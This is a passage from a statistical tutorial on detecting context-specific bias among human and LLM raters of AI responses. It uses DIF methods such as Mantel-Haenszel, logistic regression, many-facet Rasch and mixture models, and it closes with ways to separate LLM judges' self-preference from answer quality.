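On medicine, the crowd strongly prefers length and is about as sensitive to quality as the experts. With β3 set to 0, β2 is 0.89, which matches the logarithm of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. Multiplying β2 by 2.35 gives the same delta of 2.10. Cichrová and colleagues recommend the same limits of 1.0 and 1.5 for both methods.

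Logistic regression treats quality as a number, so it can use finely graded quality scores without grouping them into strata. But it assumes that each step in quality changes the log-odds by the same amount. The assumption is reasonable here, because the fitted model predicts that the experts will choose the longer medical response 20%, 46% and 75% of the time, almost exactly as they did. If the assumption failed, the analyst could give each stratum its own term.

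### A case that Mantel-Haenszel misses

Now suppose the crowd has no preference for length and simply judges less carefully. These counts are also invented, again with 100 judgments per cell:

| Longer response wins | Longer is worse | Equal quality | Longer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Experts | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 1.00 | 0.375 |

The crowd makes twice as many mistakes as the experts whenever one response is better. But the two sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula are both 6,900, so the pooled odds ratio is exactly 1 and the test detects no DIF. In logistic regression, β2 is 0 and β3 is −0.98, and the test statistic for non-uniform DIF is 19.3, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

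Rogers and Swaminathan (1993) note in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures* that Mantel-Haenszel was not designed to detect nonuniform DIF, whose effect varies across trait levels. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* simulated 384 conditions and found that logistic regression and SIBTEST, which compares the groups' average scores at each matching level, were equally powerful at detecting it.

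Crossing curves matter more for preference pairs than for test questions, because d runs from negative to positive and the curve of a careless rater without a length bias always crosses a careful rater's curve at d = 0. Mantel-Haenszel alone would therefore fail to detect one of the most common ways raters differ.

The Mantel-Haenszel test can also make carelessness look like a directional bias. Suppose the percentages in the table stay the same but longer responses are usually better, so that each group makes 20, 100 and 180 judgments in the three strata. The pooled odds ratio falls to 0.62 and delta to −1.11, which is significant and puts the prompt type in category B. An analyst would conclude that the crowd prefers short responses, when it has no length preference. Logistic regression still gives β2 = 0 and β3 = −0.98, but only if pairs coded d = 0 are equal in quality. An error in the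 zero point would shift some of the carelessness into β2.

### Testing the contrast in one model

Instead of analyzing medicine and coding separately, the analyst can pool them and add a variable T, which is 1 for medicine and 0 for coding:

logit P(Y = 1) = β0 + β1·d + β2·G + β3·d·G + β4·T + β5·d·T + β6·G·T + β7·d·G·T

The group-by-type coefficient β6 is the difference in the crowd's extra preference for length between medicine and coding. β7 is the corresponding difference in sensitivity to quality. The terms with T but not G allow for anything that affects both groups alike. For example, if the specialists' grades are spread more widely on medicine than on coding, β5 absorbs the difference.

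In the original example, sensitivity to quality hardly varies, so β3, β5 and β7 can be left out. The fitted β2 is then 0.08, which is the crowd's small lean toward length on coding. The fitted β6 is 0.81, the same contrast as before, and removing it gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 9.8 (p = 0.002). If the medical counts had come from the careless crowd instead, the difference would have appeared mainly in β7, and a test of β6 alone would have missed it.

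Without the group-by-type term β6, the pooled model averages across types and estimates that the crowd favors length by 0.48 logits everywhere, a delta of 1.14 (category B). This estimate is far too high for coding and too low for medicine. If 90% of the judgments concerned coding, as in the opening case, the average would drop to a delta of roughly 0.4 and the whole dataset would look sound.

The method extends to more prompt types by adding one group-by-type term for each type except the baseline. A single likelihood-ratio test can check all these terms together. This is better than testing twenty types separately at the 0.05 level, which would produce one false positive on average even if no type differed from the baseline. Each coefficient measures how much a type's bias differs from the baseline's. If coding is the baseline and the crowd favors length by 0.5 logits on coding prompts,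 a type with a coefficient of 0 also has a bias of 0.5 logits.

### How large is the difference?

Percentage-point differences are easier to interpret than logits or deltas, so it helps to report them too. In the original example, averaged over the three strata, the crowd chooses the longer response 17.7 percentage points more often than the experts on medical prompts and 1.7 points more often on coding prompts. For the careless crowd, the differences of +20, 0 and −20 points average to zero, but their absolute values average 13.3 points. Wallin and Huang distinguish signed summaries from absolute ones because differences can cancel in this way.

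A bias can look context-specific in percentages but not in logits, or vice versa. Suppose the experts picked the longer response 50% of the time on medicine and 5% of the time on coding. If the crowd's odds of picking it were 2.44 times the experts' on both topics, the crowd would differ from them by 21 percentage points on medicine and 6 on coding. Logits are the natural scale for data that will train a Bradley–Terry reward model, because a constant bonus for length shifts the logits by a constant amount. Percentages are more useful for estimating how many labels are wrong.

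Software for logistic regression often reports another measure, the gain in R² when the group terms enter the model. R² is roughly the share of variation that the model explains, and the usual version for DIF is Nagelkerke's, which rescales it to have a maximum of 1. Its categories have changed drastically over the years. For uniform DIF, Cichrová and colleagues list three sets of limits:

| Limits for the gain in R² | Moderate from | Large from | Medical example (0.042) |
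|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed in 1997 | 0.13 | 0.26 | Negligible |
| Proposed in 2001 | 0.035 | 0.07 | Moderate |
| Proposed in 2026 | 0.010 | 0.021 | Large |

A preference for length in category C on the delta scale could be classified as negligible under the oldest limits. In simulations with DIF of known size, the 2001 limits classified 27% of uniform cases correctly and the new limits 63%. Classifications were also inconsistent in a survey of 180,553 adolescents, where 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping more often than 11-year-olds with the same overall level of health complaints. Under the older limits, this difference was negligible by R², moderate by a measure based on percentages and large by delta.

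Classification is less reliable for non-uniform DIF. The new R² limits for it, 0.002 and 0.008, classify only 42% of simulated cases correctly, and Cichrová and colleagues advise against using them with fewer than 500 people in each group. For rater data, reporting β2 and β3 with their standard errors, along with the percentages in each stratum, is safer than relying on a letter category.

### When judgments come in clusters

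All these tests treat judgments as independent, which is rarely true of preference data because one rater makes many judgments and one pair of responses receives several. If a rater prefers long answers, fifteen judgments by that rater contain less information than fifteen judgments by different people.

Suppose each group's 300 judgments on each prompt type came from 20 raters who made 15 each. If two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the group's average is 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4 times what it would be if the judgments were independent, and standard errors are 1.55 times as large. In the original example, this raises the standard error of the medical delta from 0.44 to 0.69. Delta is still 2.10, but it is no longer significantly greater than 1.0, so medicine drops from category C to category B. The contrast between medicine and coding falls from 3.1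 standard errors to 2.0, which is barely significant at the 5% level.

Clustering by prompt can distort the result more. If the 100 judgments in a stratum concern only five pairs, each pair accounts for 20 of them. One answer with a persuasive mistake could win over every crowd rater and no expert, and that pair alone would create a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap would then reflect that one answer rather than a general difference in how the two groups judge medical answers.

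Mixed-effects logistic regression deals with both problems by adding terms that vary randomly from rater to rater and from pair to pair:

logit P(Y = 1) = (the terms above) + u + w·T + v

Here u is a rater's personal lean toward longer responses, w is how much that lean changes on medicine, and v is whatever makes the longer response in a particular pair more or less attractive to everyone. The model treats these as draws from normal distributions and estimates the spread of each distribution, rather than estimating every value freely.

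The term w matters most for context-specific bias, but it is easy to forget. If the same raters judge both prompt types, a general lean toward length mostly cancels when the analyst subtracts coding from medicine, but a lean that appears only on medicine does not. A model with u alone would therefore make the contrast look more certain than it is. The estimated spread of w also helps distinguish between two explanations for an average shift of 0.81 logits. Everyone in the crowd could shift a little, which favors retraining the crowd, or a quarter of them could shift a lot, which favors replacing those raters.

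If a persuasive mistake fools only the crowd raters, the regression needs a further term for the pair's effect on one group but not the other. Stanford's textbook applies the same idea more generally, dividing the variation in scores among models, items, raters and every combination of the three. A dataset can support such terms only if several raters from each group judge the same pairs.

LLM judges are an extreme case of clustering. A thousand verdicts from one judge come from a single rater, so they can show how that judge behaves but provide very little evidence about LLM judges in general.

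Random effects also help when some prompt types have few judgments. Wallin and Huang describe a random-effects model for test questions and combinations of demographic groups. It shrinks each combination's estimate toward the value predicted by its separate characteristics, and shrinks it more when there are fewer respondents. Applied to raters, the model would move an estimate based on a dozen veterinary judgments most of the way to the crowd's overall average, but would barely change one based on thousands of coding judgments.

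### Ordered ratings

When raters give scores instead of choosing between two responses, the analysis asks whether one group is more generous than another to responses of the same quality. In this invented example, crowd workers and experts each score 50 weak and 50 strong medical responses from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak responses, experts | 30 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
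| Weak responses, crowd | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Strong responses, experts | 5 | 15 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Strong responses, crowd | 5 | 10 | 35 | 2.6 |

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the average gap between the groups' means across strata, with each stratum weighted by its share of the focal group's ratings. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and half of the crowd's ratings fall in each stratum, so the SMD is 0.2 points. Subtracting the SMD for coding shows how much of this generosity is specific to medicine.

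The Mantel test (1963) extends the Mantel-Haenszel test to ordered scores. For each stratum, it compares the focal group's total score with the total expected if the group's mean equaled the stratum's mean. The crowd's total is 90 for weak responses, compared with an expected 82.5, and 130 for strong responses, compared with 127.5, so the total excess is 10. Each stratum's variance is the variance of all its scores, multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of ratings. These variances are 13.3 and 11.3, so the test statistic is 10² / (13.3 + 11.3) = 4.1, just above the cut-off of 3.84.

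*Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluated these methods on simulated data and ETS tests. When the two groups had the same distribution of ability, the SMD was the best descriptive measure, and the Mantel test performed about as well as four alternatives. When the groups' average abilities differed by a standard deviation and the question was highly discriminating, the Mantel test and a test based on the SMD produced too many false positives, particularly on short tests. Versions of SIBTEST did much better because they correct for measurement error in the matching score. With rater data, a project can often avoid this problem by giving both groups the same responses to score.

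The Mantel test and the SMD compare only averages, so neither would find a difference if the experts gave every response a 2 while the crowd gave half of them a 1 and half a 3. A cumulative logit model covers the whole scale by treating each step as a separate yes-or-no outcome, first whether the response scored at least 2 and then whether it scored 3. For weak responses in the example, the crowd's odds are 2.25 times the experts' odds at both steps, so the crowd is more generous across the scale. For strong responses, the odds ratio is 1 at the lower step and 1.56 at the upper one, so the crowd is more generous only with the top score. Wallin and Huang's version of the model allows either a single group difference for all steps or a different one for each.

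These methods also work for pairs if raters can say how much better one response is. On the five-option scale mentioned earlier, the analyst would score each choice from 1 ("shorter much better") to 5 ("longer much better") and stratify by the difference in quality. The data then include ties, which the two-by-two tables exclude, and can show whether a crowd's preference for long medical answers is slight or strong.

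## Item response and many-facet Rasch models

The Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests relied on specialists who had already graded every response. Item response models do not need those grades, because they estimate both the quality of each response and the raters' biases from the ratings. A response with two ratings gets a less certain estimate than one with twenty.

The drawback is that the measure of quality now comes from the same raters being tested for bias. Humphry and Montuoro describe this problem for exams in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*. The Rasch model estimates a student's ability from the total score, so a group with an unfair advantage on every question appears more able, and a DIF test finds no discrepancy. In the same way, if all raters overrate long medical answers, the model will attribute the high ratings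 to better quality.

### The two-parameter model with group shifts

Suppose crowd workers and experts accept or reject responses on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Each combination of criterion and prompt type, such as medical accuracy, takes the place of a test question. Wallin and Huang write the multiple-group version of the two-parameter model as

logit P(accept) = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

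Here θ is the response's quality, a is how sharply acceptance depends on quality, and d is how readily raters accept a response of quality zero. Each combination has its own values of a and d. The shifts γ and δ are zero for the experts, who are the reference group. For the crowd, γ is extra sensitivity to quality and δ is extra leniency at θ = 0.

For medical accuracy, suppose that a = 1.5 and d = −0.5, and that the crowd has δ = 0.8 and γ = −0.5. The crowd then accepts a poor response (θ = −1) 33% of the time, while the experts accept it 12% of the time. The two groups accept a very good response (θ = 2) at nearly the same rate, 91% for the crowd and 92% for the experts.

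If the groups judged different responses, the analyst also needs an anchor to put them on one scale. The analyst can then check whether the shifts are zero with any of three tests, which address nearly the same hypothesis but require fitting different models. The last column applies them to the earlier stratum in which the crowd picked the longer medical answer 40 times out of 100 and the experts 20 times, because that case is simple enough to check by hand.

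| Test | Models fitted | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio | With and without the shifts | How much worse the fit is without them | 9.7 |
| Wald | With the shifts only | How large they are relative to their standard errors | 9.2 |
| Score | Without the shifts only | How quickly the fit would improve if they could vary | 9.5 |

All three results are far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. The tests nearly always agree in large samples, so the choice between them can be based on convenience. The score test suits a first screening of many criteria and prompt types because a single fitted model can be used for all of them. The Wald test is the least reliable of the three when a group almost always gives the same verdict, because the standard error becomes very large.

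### The many-facet Rasch model

Most rating projects use a scale with more than two points and want to know about individual raters as well as groups. The many-facet Rasch model handles both. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, defines a facet as anything in the rating situation that is assumed to affect scores systematically. For AI responses scored on several criteria, the model is

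ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − b − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives score k instead of the score just below it. The terms on the right are all in logits:

- θ is the quality of the response.
- b is the difficulty of the criterion. If responses rarely score well on accuracy, accuracy has a high b.
- α is the rater's severity.
- τ_k is the threshold for score k, which shows how hard it is to move up to that score from the one below.

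Suppose a rater with α = 0.3 scores a response with θ = 1.0 on a criterion with b = 0.2. The four-point scale has thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 for scores 2, 3 and 4. Then θ − b − α = 0.5, and subtracting each threshold gives log-odds of 1.5 for a 2 over a 1, 0.5 for a 3 over a 2, and −0.5 for a 4 over a 3. The most likely score is 3.

In this form the rater is equally strict about everything. To let severity depend on the prompt type, the analyst adds an interaction term φ for each pairing of rater and prompt type:

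ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − b − α − τ_k − φ

Suppose φ is zero for this rater on coding and −0.5 on medicine, which means that the rater is half a logit more lenient there. For two responses of the same quality, the model predicts these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 2.88 |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 3.22 |

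The odds of a 4 over a 3 rise from 0.61 to 1.00, a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. The same factor applies at every step of the scale, so the odds of a 4 over a 2, which is two steps, rise by a factor of 2.72. The average score rises by only a third of a point, but the medical response is far more likely to get top marks.

A correction that leaves out the interaction can make some scores more biased. The model can convert a response's estimated quality into the score a rater of average severity would have given it. This rater is strict overall, so without the interaction, the correction would raise all their scores. But on medicine the rater's severity is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is lenient, so those scores should be lowered.

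φ cancels in a preference pair, so the interaction has to apply to the bonus for a feature such as length instead. Adding 0.5 logits to the length bonus raises the longer answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 62%.

Besides differences in rater severity, *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) covers overuse of the middle of the scale, randomness, and halo effects, in which a general impression influences the scores on every criterion. Overusing middle scores can look like context-specific bias. A rater who avoids extremes will score weak responses too high and strong ones too low, so if the medical responses are weaker than the coding ones, the rater will seem lenient on medicine.

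*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) accounts for a rater's preference for middle scores by giving each rater separate thresholds. On a three-point scale, a response in the middle of the scale gets a 2 about 58% of the time if the rater's thresholds are at −1 and 1, and about 91% of the time if they are at −3 and 3. The spread of a rater's thresholds therefore measures this preference separately from severity. Estimating the extra thresholds requires more data, and raters must still score enough of the same responses to link their scales.

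### Two ways to test for differential rater functioning

One technique is to divide the estimate of φ by its standard error. An estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 gives t = −2.5, which would usually count as significant. With very few ratings, even a large t can be weak evidence. In an example from the Council of Europe guide, one rater scored an examinee 3.57 logits more favorably than the model predicted, with a t of 3.08, but the estimate came from only three ratings and the p-value was 0.09.

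The widely used program Facets estimates interactions in two stages, according to the Winsteps manual page *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*. It first estimates the main effects and fixes them. It then estimates each interaction from the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the expected scores.

The other technique, separated measurements, splits the ratings by condition and estimates each rater's severity in each part. The analyst holds the other facets at common values so the severities are comparable, then divides their difference by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Sachdeva and Boudol used this to test whether the order of survey questions affected language models that rated hateful comments. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity with the questions in the original order and in reverse. The largest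 change, for GPT-OSS 120B, was equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.84.

The two techniques can give different answers because they use different baselines. The two-stage method compares a rater's severity on one prompt type with that rater's average severity, which depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a rater's severity is 0.3 on coding and −0.2 on medicine. If 90% of the ratings are on coding, the average is about 0.25, so the interactions are about 0.05 for coding and −0.45 for medicine. If the ratings are split equally, the interactions are 0.25 and −0.25. The difference between the two severities is 0.5 in both cases.

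With equal numbers of medicine and coding ratings, a rater whose only fault is leniency on medicine also looks biased on coding. Wind (2022) uses the term artificial differential rater functioning (DRF) for cases where statistical artifacts cause raters to be wrongly flagged, and adapts a step-by-step method from DIF research to separate artificial DRF from real DRF.

Testing each interaction against zero can also miss a difference that a direct comparison would detect. In the language-exam data, one rater's interaction was −0.17 for women's essays and 0.19 for men's, with t values of −0.80 and 0.91. The difference was 0.36, with a t of about 1.2. Neither approach showed significant bias here, but in a larger sample the direct comparison would become significant first.

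Separated measurements can also let the thresholds differ between conditions. If an LLM judge uses more extreme scores on medicine, separate thresholds can account for the change, whereas a model with common thresholds may turn part of it into a false interaction. But each condition needs enough ratings for a separate fit, and the method becomes hard to manage with many prompt types. Sachdeva and Boudol used interaction terms when they compared nine language models on comments about 14 identity groups. About six of the 126 terms would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so analysts should correct for the number of tests.

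*analyze_dff*, the manual page for an R function, describes a quicker check that compares the average gap between observed and expected scores across groups without refitting the model. The result is in score points instead of logits, so the page describes it as a screening procedure.

Analysts also have to decide whether to test for bias in groups of raters or in individual raters. The language-testing researcher Eckes describes a study of English literature essays in which the raters as a group showed no bias related to students' gender, but some individual raters did. An interaction between rater group and prompt type would hide such individual biases because it averages across the raters in each group.

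### Rasch trees

All these tests compare groups or conditions that the analyst has chosen. A Rasch tree instead searches for groups using the recorded features. Suppose 400 raters accept or reject the same 30 responses, and the project has recorded each rater's age, training and hours of experience. The raters take the place of students and the responses that of test questions, so a lenient rater resembles an able student, and a response that few raters accept resembles a hard question.

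The procedure first fits one Rasch model to all raters. It then sorts the raters by each feature in turn and checks whether the model's errors change systematically across that order. For example, the errors will change with experience if new raters accept the medical responses more often than the model predicts and experienced raters accept them less often. When the change is larger than chance would explain, the procedure splits the raters at the point that most improves the fit, such as 50 hours of experience. It repeats the search within each branch until it finds no more significant changes or the branches become too small.

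A split means that the groups of raters disagree about which responses are harder to accept. Differences in general leniency do not produce a split, because the model already includes a leniency parameter for each rater. When only a few responses or criteria are affected, item-focused trees fit a separate set of splits for each one.

The method assumes that the project has recorded the features that matter, or close substitutes for them. A substitute can suggest the wrong cause. For example, if the company rewrote its medical guidelines in March, a split on experience may reflect whether raters were trained before or after the rewrite. A tree also represents a gradual change as a sudden one, so a split at 50 hours doesn't necessarily mean that ratings change abruptly at that point. Searching through many possible splits also creates false alarms unless the test corrects for the search.

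### Mixture models

The data may not record the relevant feature, such as which raters check medical claims and which go by tone. Mixture models infer such hidden groups, called latent classes, from the pattern of ratings.

Suppose 70% of raters are neutral about length and 30% favor it. When two medical answers are equally good, neutral raters choose the longer one half the time and the others choose it 75% of the time. One rater chooses the longer answer in 8 pairs out of 10. A particular sequence with 8 such choices has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 for a neutral rater and 0.75⁸ × 0.25² = 0.00626 for one who favors length. Weighting these by the sizes of the groups gives a probability of

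(0.3 × 0.00626) / (0.3 × 0.00626 + 0.7 × 0.00098) = 0.73

that the rater favors length. In practice, the model has to estimate the group sizes and preferences too. It alternates between calculating each rater's probabilities of membership and updating the description of each group. Simply assigning this rater to the length-favoring group would ignore a 27% chance of being wrong.

Mixture models assume that raters, or responses, fall into a small number of distinct groups, and they will describe the data that way even if preferences for length vary smoothly from person to person. Wallin and Huang point out another problem, which arises when the classes group the objects being measured. If most medical responses are adequate and a few are terrible, a model that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of quality will fit badly. Adding a second class will improve the fit, even though every rater treats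 both classes the same way.

They suggest comparing three models to guard against this. The first has a single class, the second has classes that differ only in the distribution of quality, and the third also lets the way raters respond to quality differ between classes. Only an improvement from the second model to the third is evidence of DIF. The usual cut-offs for likelihood-ratio tests are generally invalid for choosing the number of classes. The fitting procedure can also reach different answers from different starting points, so analysts should run it many times. Even stable classes can't be interpreted until outside information shows what the members of each class have in common.

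*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to ten people who labeled 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The model treated the comments as students and the annotators as test questions. It gave each cluster of annotators its own scale of how racist a comment was. The model is nonparametric because the number of clusters was not fixed beforehand.

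The model found two clusters, of six and four annotators, whose scales correlated at 0.60. The larger cluster included both strict and lenient annotators, so the clusters did not simply reflect strictness. For a comment of average severity, one member of that cluster had about a 2% chance of choosing the racist label and another had a 54% chance. Annotators in both clusters identified offensive language and stereotypes as racist and neutral news reporting as not racist. The clusters differed mainly on comments containing political language and opinion, a context-specific difference that nobody had specified in advance.

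The study is weaker evidence that there are exactly two kinds of annotator. The model assigned each annotator to a single cluster, so it could not represent someone who shared both perspectives. Ten annotators with similar backgrounds are also too few to show how common either perspective is. Without an independent standard of racism, the results can't show which cluster, if either, was biased. Cucco and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as error.

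### What to do when the model does not fit

Raters never follow a Rasch model exactly. Rasch practitioners treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the definition of quality, and they avoid changing the model. Other statisticians add parameters so that the model describes the raters better.

Rasch practitioners want measurements that do not depend on who did the rating. When the data fit a Rasch model, the total score contains all the information needed to estimate quality, and the estimates do not depend on the choice of raters. The Council of Europe guide notes that the two-parameter model lacks this independence. If a rater's medical scores don't fit the model, a Rasch practitioner would investigate the rater or rewrite the guidelines before using the scores.

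Letting sensitivity vary can also reduce the influence of accurate raters when they are in the minority. Suppose eight of ten raters reward length in medical answers and two reward accuracy. The estimated quality will mostly follow the eight, so the two accurate raters will seem insensitive to quality, and a two-parameter model will give their ratings less weight. A Rasch model weights all ten equally, so the result is still poor, but the accurate raters keep more influence.

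The reason to change the model is that raters do differ in these ways. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* lists severity, consistency and overuse of a few scores as common rater characteristics that affect accuracy. *Rater-Mediated Domain Response Functions* contrasts a Rasch rater with one whose model includes a reluctance to give low ratings. Ignoring such differences can create false evidence of context-specific bias. Suppose a rater is half as sensitive to quality as everyone else, and quality averages −1 for medical responses and +1 for coding responses. The rater will seem 0.5 logits too lenient on medicine and 0.5 logits too strict on coding, even though their sensitivity is the same in both.

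Overall measures of fit are a poor guide to whether such problems exist. By one rule of thumb, fit is satisfactory if about 5% or fewer of the standardized residuals (the gaps between actual and expected scores) are at least 2 in absolute value and about 1% or fewer are at least 3. The Council of Europe's language-exam data met this standard, with 5.1% and 0.2%. Yet in 10 of the 54 pairings of rater and criterion, the rater was stricter or more lenient than the model predicted, with an interaction t of at least 2 in absolute value. Chance would produce about three such pairings.

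It makes sense to use both approaches to detect bias. An analyst can start with a Rasch model, look for interactions between raters and prompt types, and then switch to a more flexible model that lets each rater's sensitivity vary. If a rater's leniency on medical prompts then disappears, the more likely fault is low sensitivity on every kind of prompt. If it remains, the analyst should examine the medical ratings. The analyst should also be wary of the flexible model's quality estimates if most of the raters could share the bias.

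## Finding a matching variable for response quality

Preference data have no obvious equivalent of a student's total score, because the only judgment of a response may be the one being tested for bias. The worked examples avoided this problem by assuming that specialists had graded every response correctly. Real projects have to find a substitute measure of quality, and errors in that measure can look like rater bias.

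### Short performance tests

Test designers face the same shortage with performance tests, in which students write an essay or make something instead of answering dozens of short questions. One or two tasks fill the testing time, leaving few other answers to match students on. Zwick, Donoghue and Grima (1993), in *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Performance Tests*, point out that studying DIF in these tests requires deciding how to define the matching variable. They also warn that some performance tasks may be more likely than conventional questions to depend on skills the test isn't meant to measure.

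Welch and Miller (1995), in *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Direct Writing Assessments*, tried several combinations of internal and external matching variables on a writing test. Their results generally did not support external variables, such as scores on a separate test, and they expected the problem to continue. A separate test can reliably measure the wrong skill, such as grammar when the essay is meant to test argument.

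*Testing for Differential Item Functioning in Performance Assessments* (Chen, Liu and Zumbo, 2018) lists other options, including adjusting statistically for background variables and matching students on them. One form of matching uses propensity scores, which estimate how likely someone with given characteristics is to belong to the focal group. With preference data, an analyst could match each expert-judged pair to a crowd-judged pair with the same topic, the same two AI systems and similar lengths. This balances the two sets only on variables the project recorded. If a manager sent certain pairs to experts because an answer looked dangerous, without recording the reason, the sets will still differ.

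### Substitutes for a total score

A project can check some responses mechanically, by running a program against tests, checking a proof with a proof checker or comparing a stated fact with a reference. Matching on the result holds correctness constant without relying on anyone's taste. But two programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in readability, and a rater who prefers the more readable one may seem biased. A bigger problem is that tests exist for much of coding, where the crowd in the opening case had no length bias, but not for most medical advice.

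Expert grades cover more kinds of prompt, but matching on them controls for quality as experts see it, including the experts' biases. The experts who grade the responses should not be the ones whose votes the analyst compares with the crowd's. If the same verdict serves as both grade and vote, the experts will have chosen the longer response whenever it was graded better, and any crowd rater who makes an ordinary mistake will look insensitive to quality.

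The average verdict of other raters is the closest equivalent to a total score. Matching on it holds constant whatever those raters agree on, so any bias they share will count as quality. The average is also noisy when there are few votes. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences rather than error. If a single vote has a reliability of 0.23, the average of 5 votes has a reliability of 0.6, but it takes about 13 votes to reach 0.8 and 30 to reach 0.9.

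LLM judges can supply 30 verdicts cheaply, but their consensus may not match human preferences. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges and note that LLM consensus and human preferences can differ systematically even without the effect of response order. They prove that relying on the LLM consensus reduces error when human votes are scarce, but that any fixed mismatch eventually outweighs this benefit. If there are 20 items to rank and the mismatch adds 0.01 to the average log-loss (a measure of prediction error) per comparison, their formula implies that human votes alone become more accurate after about 900 comparisons.

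A reward model's score is available for every response, but matching on it also controls for any bias the model learned from its training labels. Suppose the crowd gives longer medical answers a bonus of 1 logit, and a reward model trained on its votes has learned that bonus exactly. When two answers have equal reward scores, the longer one is 1 logit worse in quality. The crowd picks it 50% of the time, and unbiased experts pick it 27% of the time. The gap between the groups is still 1 logit, but the crowd now looks neutral and the experts look biased against length. An analyst with only the crowd's votes would find no bias.

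The last candidate is the overall strength of the two systems, taken from a leaderboard. This controls for how good the systems are on average, but their strengths on medicine can be very different. Suppose 90% of prompts concern coding and 10% concern medicine, and system A is 0.1 logits worse than system B on coding but 0.9 logits better on medicine. Their average strengths are then equal. If A also writes longer answers, unbiased raters will pick the longer medical answer 71% of the time, and the analysis will wrongly show a preference for length. Estimating strengths separately for each prompt type would fix this, but only with votes from raters who don't share the suspected bias.

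### Separating self-preference from quality

LLM judges often choose their own answers over those of other models, which may be due to bias or to their answers being better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate these explanations by using gold judgments, which stand in for true quality. They had pairs of language models answer 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. They then asked each model to choose between its own answer and its rival's, showing the answers in both orders to reduce position bias. The gold judgment for each pair was the majority vote of three other language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3).

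The bias score is how often the judge picks its own answer, minus how often the gold judges pick that answer. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Rival | Judge picks its own answer | Gold judges pick it | Bias score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 50.0% | 45.5% | +4.5 |
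| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 51.4% | +14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it | 61.0% | 48.6% | +12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.8% | 18.2% | +25.6 |

Qwen chose its own answers slightly more than half the time, but the gold judges chose them even more often, so Qwen's rate is not evidence of self-preference. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct may favor its own answers, since it chose them exactly half the time and the gold judges chose them less often.

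The largest score in the table, +25.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, is harder to interpret. This is a base model, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and its answers were much worse than its rival's. A judge that flipped a coin would have chosen them 50% of the time and scored +31.8 without any self-preference, so the +25.6 could come from random choices. The results for Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better evidence of self-preference because their answers were about as good as their rivals', so a coin-flipping judge would have scored close to zero.

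The same problem affects an experiment on style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one "attractive" style, and Llama-3.1-8B's bias score against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. They conclude that a shared style reduces self-preference, but Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answers about as often after the rewriting (49.8%) as before (49.5%). The score fell because the gold judges favored those answers more often, 42.6% of the time instead of 30.8%.

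Using the gold verdict as a matching variable, instead of subtracting its average, would help separate carelessness from self-preference. A careless judge picks its own answer too often when the gold judges reject it and too rarely when they favor it, whereas a judge with a self-preference picks it too often in both cases.

The gold judgments are also only a proxy. On 100 prompts for each of three pairs of models, the overall win rates from gold judges and from people differed by at most 3 points, but the individual verdicts agreed only 74% of the time. A DIF analysis depends on individual verdicts because they determine which stratum each pair of responses goes into. In a separate check, the gold judges agreed with one another 81% to 87% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect preferences that language models share, which this method would count as quality.

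### How a noisy grade creates false DIF

Suppose a company sends routine medical cases to crowd workers and hard ones to experts. AI responses to the hard cases are 1 logit worse on average, so the responses the crowd rates average +0.5 and those the experts rate average −0.5. Both groups apply the same standard. Specialists grade all the responses, and within each set the grades have a reliability of 0.6.

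Now take a response graded 0 from each set. In the crowd's set this grade is below average, so the response was probably graded a little too harshly. In the experts' set it is above average, so the response was probably graded a little too generously. The expected quality lies between the grade and the average of the set:

expected quality = average + reliability × (grade − average)

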